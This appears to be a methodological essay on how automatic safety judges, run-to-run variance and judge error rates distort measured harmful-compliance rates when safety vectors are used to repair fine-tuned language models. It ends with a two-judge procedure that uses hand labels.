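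Bhardwaj and colleagues left out the answers that GPT-4's content filter blocked, which could also bias their results. If the filter blocks mainly harmful answers, leaving them out lowers the measured harm more for the fine-tuned model than for the repaired one, and the repair looks weaker than it is. For example, if a model gives 150 harmful answers to 550 questions and the filter blocks 50 of them, the measured rate is 100 out of 500, or 20%, instead of 27%. Bhardwaj and colleagues report a large overlap among the blocked cases, presumably between models, which suggests that the filter reacted mostly to the questions. That makes the comparison fairer, though the blocked questions were probably among the most harmful.

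Knowing that two papers both used GPT-4 is not enough to make their rates comparable. These are the harmful compliance rates for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, before any fine-tuning or repair:

| Prompt set | RESTA paper | Safety Arithmetic paper |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.51% | 19.81% |
| DangerousQA | 1.51% | 8.50% |
| HarmfulQA | 1.53% | 23.99% |

Bhardwaj and colleagues used only samples of AdvBench and HarmfulQA, but chance is very unlikely to explain gaps this large. The two teams may have given GPT-4 different instructions. Hazra and colleagues also told the model under test to provide only the answer, which may have discouraged refusals. We can't tell from the published numbers how much each difference contributed. Because of the gaps, RESTA's repaired low-rank models, at 10.28% on AdvBench, appear about twice as safe as the untouched Llama-2 in the Safety Arithmetic paper.

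### SafeGene under two judges

Wang, Kou and colleagues checked SafeGene with a second judge, but only on Qwen2.5-7B. For their main results, they used Beaver-dam-7B to judge the answers to every prompt in BeaverTails, AdvBench and DirectRefusal. For the check, they used Qwen3.5-Flash to label 2,400 answers, sampling 200 prompts from each set for each of the four fine-tuning tasks.

| Judge | Original model | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
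|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-dam-7B, average of the three sets | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash, successful attacks | 56 | 80 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash, as a share of 2,400 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 0.5% |

The repair reduced harmful answers under both judges, but by 24% under Beaver-dam-7B and 86% under Qwen3.5-Flash. The repaired model was about as safe as the original under Beaver-dam-7B, but gave 80% fewer harmful answers than the original under Qwen3.5-Flash.

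The different samples don't explain this. At Beaver-dam-7B's rate, about 1,030 of the 2,400 answers from the fine-tuned models would be judged harmful, and Qwen3.5-Flash judged 80 harmful. The fall from 80 to 11 is far too large to be chance. The rise from 56 to 80 is less certain, partly because the original model has no fine-tuning task, so its 56 might be 14 successful attacks on one set of 600 prompts, counted four times.

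The instructions probably matter more. Qwen3.5-Flash received only the answer and judged whether the text itself contained harmful content. "Yes, that would work" is harmless on its own but not as a reply to someone planning a poisoning. Beaver-dam-7B labels the question and answer together, so it can catch such replies, but it may also flag a safe answer because the question is alarming. It flagged 24% of the original Qwen model's answers on AdvBench, which is suspiciously high for a safety-trained model facing direct harmful requests.

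Wang, Kou and colleagues describe the two sets of results as largely consistent. They also warn that automatic judges can mislabel refusals, harmless discussions of sensitive topics and harmful answers. The two sets agree on the direction of the change, which is good evidence that SafeGene made this model safer, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

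If the judge's error rates are known, a short calculation can correct the measured rate. Call the share of truly harmful answers that the judge labels harmful its detection rate, d, and the share of harmless answers that it labels harmful its false alarm rate, f. "Truly harmful" here means harmful according to careful human labels. With a true rate t, the measured rate is

m = dt + f(1 − t),

and solving for t gives

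t = (m − f) ÷ (d − f).

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. If a repair cuts the true rate of harmful answers from 30% to 5%, the measured rate falls from 30.5% to 9.25%. That is a drop of 70%, compared with a true drop of 83%. Applying the formula to the measured 9.25% gives (9.25 − 5) ÷ 85 = 0.05, which is the true rate of 5%.

False alarms matter most when a model is nearly safe, because almost every answer is then harmless. This judge would label about 5% of answers harmful even for a perfectly safe model. If the measured rate levels off near 5% as γ increases, the safety vector may therefore have removed nearly all the harm, and small differences in the rate at the largest values of γ may be due only to false alarms.

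*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, provides real error rates. Annotators labelled 500 answers without knowing the model, the defence or the judge's label:

| Human label | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 271 | 43 |
| Unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge detected 183 of 186 unsafe answers (98.4%) and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones (13.7%), often because of their topic rather than their content. Overall agreement was 90.8%, but this figure doesn't show that almost all the errors were false alarms. With these error rates, a true fall in unsafe answers from 30% to 5% would appear as a fall from 39% to 18%. The paper argues that its judge overstates harm and therefore understates the benefit of the defence. This is right as long as the error rates are the same with and without the defence.

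The correction also adds uncertainty. If a team estimates a 5% false alarm rate from 100 harmless answers, the standard error is 2.2 points. In the example above, this uncertainty alone gives the corrected rate of 5% a 95% interval from about 0% to 10%. A corrected rate well below zero usually means that the team estimated the error rates on a different kind of answer.

### When the errors change with γ

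The formula can be used to compare values of γ only if the error rates at each value are known. SafeGene's results give reason to doubt that these rates stay fixed. If they did, and both judges applied the same definition of harm, one judge's measured rate would be a linear function of the other's, because each would be a linear function of the same true rate. The line through the results for the original and fine-tuned Qwen models predicts about 58 successful attacks on the repaired model under Qwen3.5-Flash. The actual number was 11, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Either the judges apply different definitions of harm, or the repair changed the error rates of at least one of them.

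A larger γ could change the judge's error rate in several ways. A mildly repaired model may comply in full or refuse outright, and both are easy to label. A more strongly repaired model may give a warning followed by half of the instructions, which a judge can easily miss. It may also discuss the dangerous topic safely more often, and a judge can mistake this for harmful compliance. At a very large γ, the text may become incoherent.

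In this invented example, judge A's detection rate for harmful answers stays at 90%, but it raises more false alarms as the text deteriorates. Judge B's false alarm rate stays at 2%, but it misses more harmful answers as they become evasive.

| γ | True rate | A's false alarm rate | Rate under A | B's detection rate | Rate under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 5% | 30.5% | 90% | 28.4% |
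| 0.5 | 12% | 5% | 15.2% | 90% | 12.6% |
| 1 | 5% | 8% | 12.1% | 70% | 5.4% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 20% | 23.5% | 40% | 3.9% |

The true rate of harmful compliance is the same at γ = 1 and γ = 1.5. At γ = 1.5, the repair seems to have overshot badly under judge A but to be still improving under judge B. A team that minimised harmful compliance would therefore choose γ = 1 with judge A and γ = 1.5 with judge B.

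Real judges make errors like A's. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* found that models fine-tuned on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, often answered harmful questions with a single character. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these replies unsafe. In a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the harmful rate was 27.0% before fine-tuning, 48.7% after it, and 4.5% in the safest of the versions repaired with SafeLoRA. The paper reports that SafeLoRA also reduced the loss of coherence on this task, so part of that drop may have come from replies becoming readable again.

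LSSF may have the same problem, because it used Llama Guard 3 on models trained to sort news stories and questions into categories. If those models sometimes answered a harmful request with a category name, Llama Guard 3 could have wrongly flagged those answers as harmful and inflated the models' harmful rates before the repair.

The apparent overshooting in EnchTable's sweep also needs checking. MD-Judge tended to label broken answers unsafe, so some of the rise above β = 0.12 could come from broken answers that aren't harmful. Reading the answers at β = 0.12 and at a larger value would quickly show whether it does.

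### How well judges match people

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) compared automatic judges with two of its own researchers, who labelled 240 answers independently and then resolved their disagreements. They used three labels: safe or a refusal, ambiguous or partial, and harmful compliance. Only 132 answers ended up clearly safe or harmful. On those, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (78%) and Llama Guard 102 times (77%).

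These figures probably understate the judges' accuracy on ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the judges disagreed. When two judges disagree on a clear case, one of them must be wrong, so including more disagreements lowers their combined accuracy. The 108 ambiguous answers are a more basic problem. A judge that must choose between "safe" and "unsafe" has to force each partial answer into one category, and even with a better judge, someone would still have to decide where those answers belong.

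A judge can also do well in its original validation and poorly on new answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels while varying the type of attack, the attacked model and the topic. Accuracy depended heavily on the combination of attack and model. Each combination had equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges often did little better than that under these changes, and adjusting the threshold for labelling an answer harmful didn't solve the problem.

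Attacks can produce distorted text that a mildly repaired model would rarely write, so judges may do better on an ordinary sweep over γ. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that error rates from another paper apply. For example, the SORRY-Bench classifier agreed well with people when its creators tested it, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but that is weak evidence of its accuracy on a model at γ = 1.5.

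### Variation from run to run

Even with the same prompts and judge, a second training run can give a different compliance rate. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless datasets, five times each, changing the random seed, which determines choices such as the order of the training examples. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model's compliance rate ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds.

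A range of nine points over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about four points. If two methods both vary this much and each is run once, chance alone could easily put them ten points apart. Averaging five runs of each method would reduce that gap to about five points. Most cases varied less, but many published leads of one repair method over another are smaller than five points. RESTA, Safety Arithmetic, LSSF and SafeGene don't appear to report results over several training seeds.

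A model's answers also vary, because chat models usually choose each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times at a temperature of 0.7, the results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One model scolded the user when first asked for an attack on Asian students, but wrote xenophobic remarks when asked again. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, but it can make a model look safer than it will be for users. On average, the fine-tuned Llama models complied with harmful requests more often at 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference.

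Training noise affects a sweep less than a comparison of methods, because every value of γ starts from the same fine-tuned model and safety vector. But the best γ for one pair may change if either is retrained. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeated runs despite the extra training required, and suggest that reviewers compare the value of five runs on one model with that of one run on each of five models.

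### A procedure with two judges

The following procedure tests whether a choice of γ depends on the judge. It takes a few hundred hand labels, which is little work compared with training the models.

1. Generate the answers once for each γ, at the temperature users will have, and save them. Both judges should label exactly the same answers, with the question included.
2. Check coherence before safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* recommends always measuring the answers' perplexity, for which the researchers used a separate language model. Someone should also read a sample, since a short answer such as "B" may need a human to recognise it as meaningless. Report incoherent answers as a separate share, not as safe or harmful ones.
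3. Use two judges of different origin, such as a trained classifier and a general language model from another developer. Neither should come from the same family as the repaired model, and they shouldn't share training data, because similar judges may make the same mistakes.
4. At each γ, hand-label some answers that both judges call harmful, some that both call safe, and some on which they disagree. The people labelling them should not know the γ or the judges' labels.
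5. Allow an "ambiguous" label, and calculate the harmful rate twice, once with ambiguous answers as harmful and once as harmless.
6. Apply the same rule for choosing γ to each judge's results and to the hand-labelled estimate. If they lead to different values, rely on the hand labels, and add more of them near the values in dispute.
7. Repeat the test at the chosen γ with several training seeds, if the budget allows.

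The hand labels from step 4 give an estimate of the true rate without any assumption about fixed error rates. Multiply each group's share of all answers by the share of its hand-labelled answers that people called harmful, and add the results. Suppose there are 500 answers at one γ:

| Group | Answers | Hand-labelled | Harmful according to people | Contribution to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
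| Both judges say harmful | 20 | 20 | 18 | 3.6 points |
| Judges disagree | 60 | 30 | 9 | 3.6 points |
| Both judges say safe | 420 | 60 | 1 | 1.4 points |

The estimated harmful compliance rate is 8.6%. Dividing the 28 harmful answers by the 110 hand labels would give 25%, which is too high because the sample over-represents suspicious answers. More labels would help most in the last row, where a single harmful answer adds 1.4 points to the estimate. A team that labels only flagged answers and disagreements could therefore miss a large part of the remaining harm.
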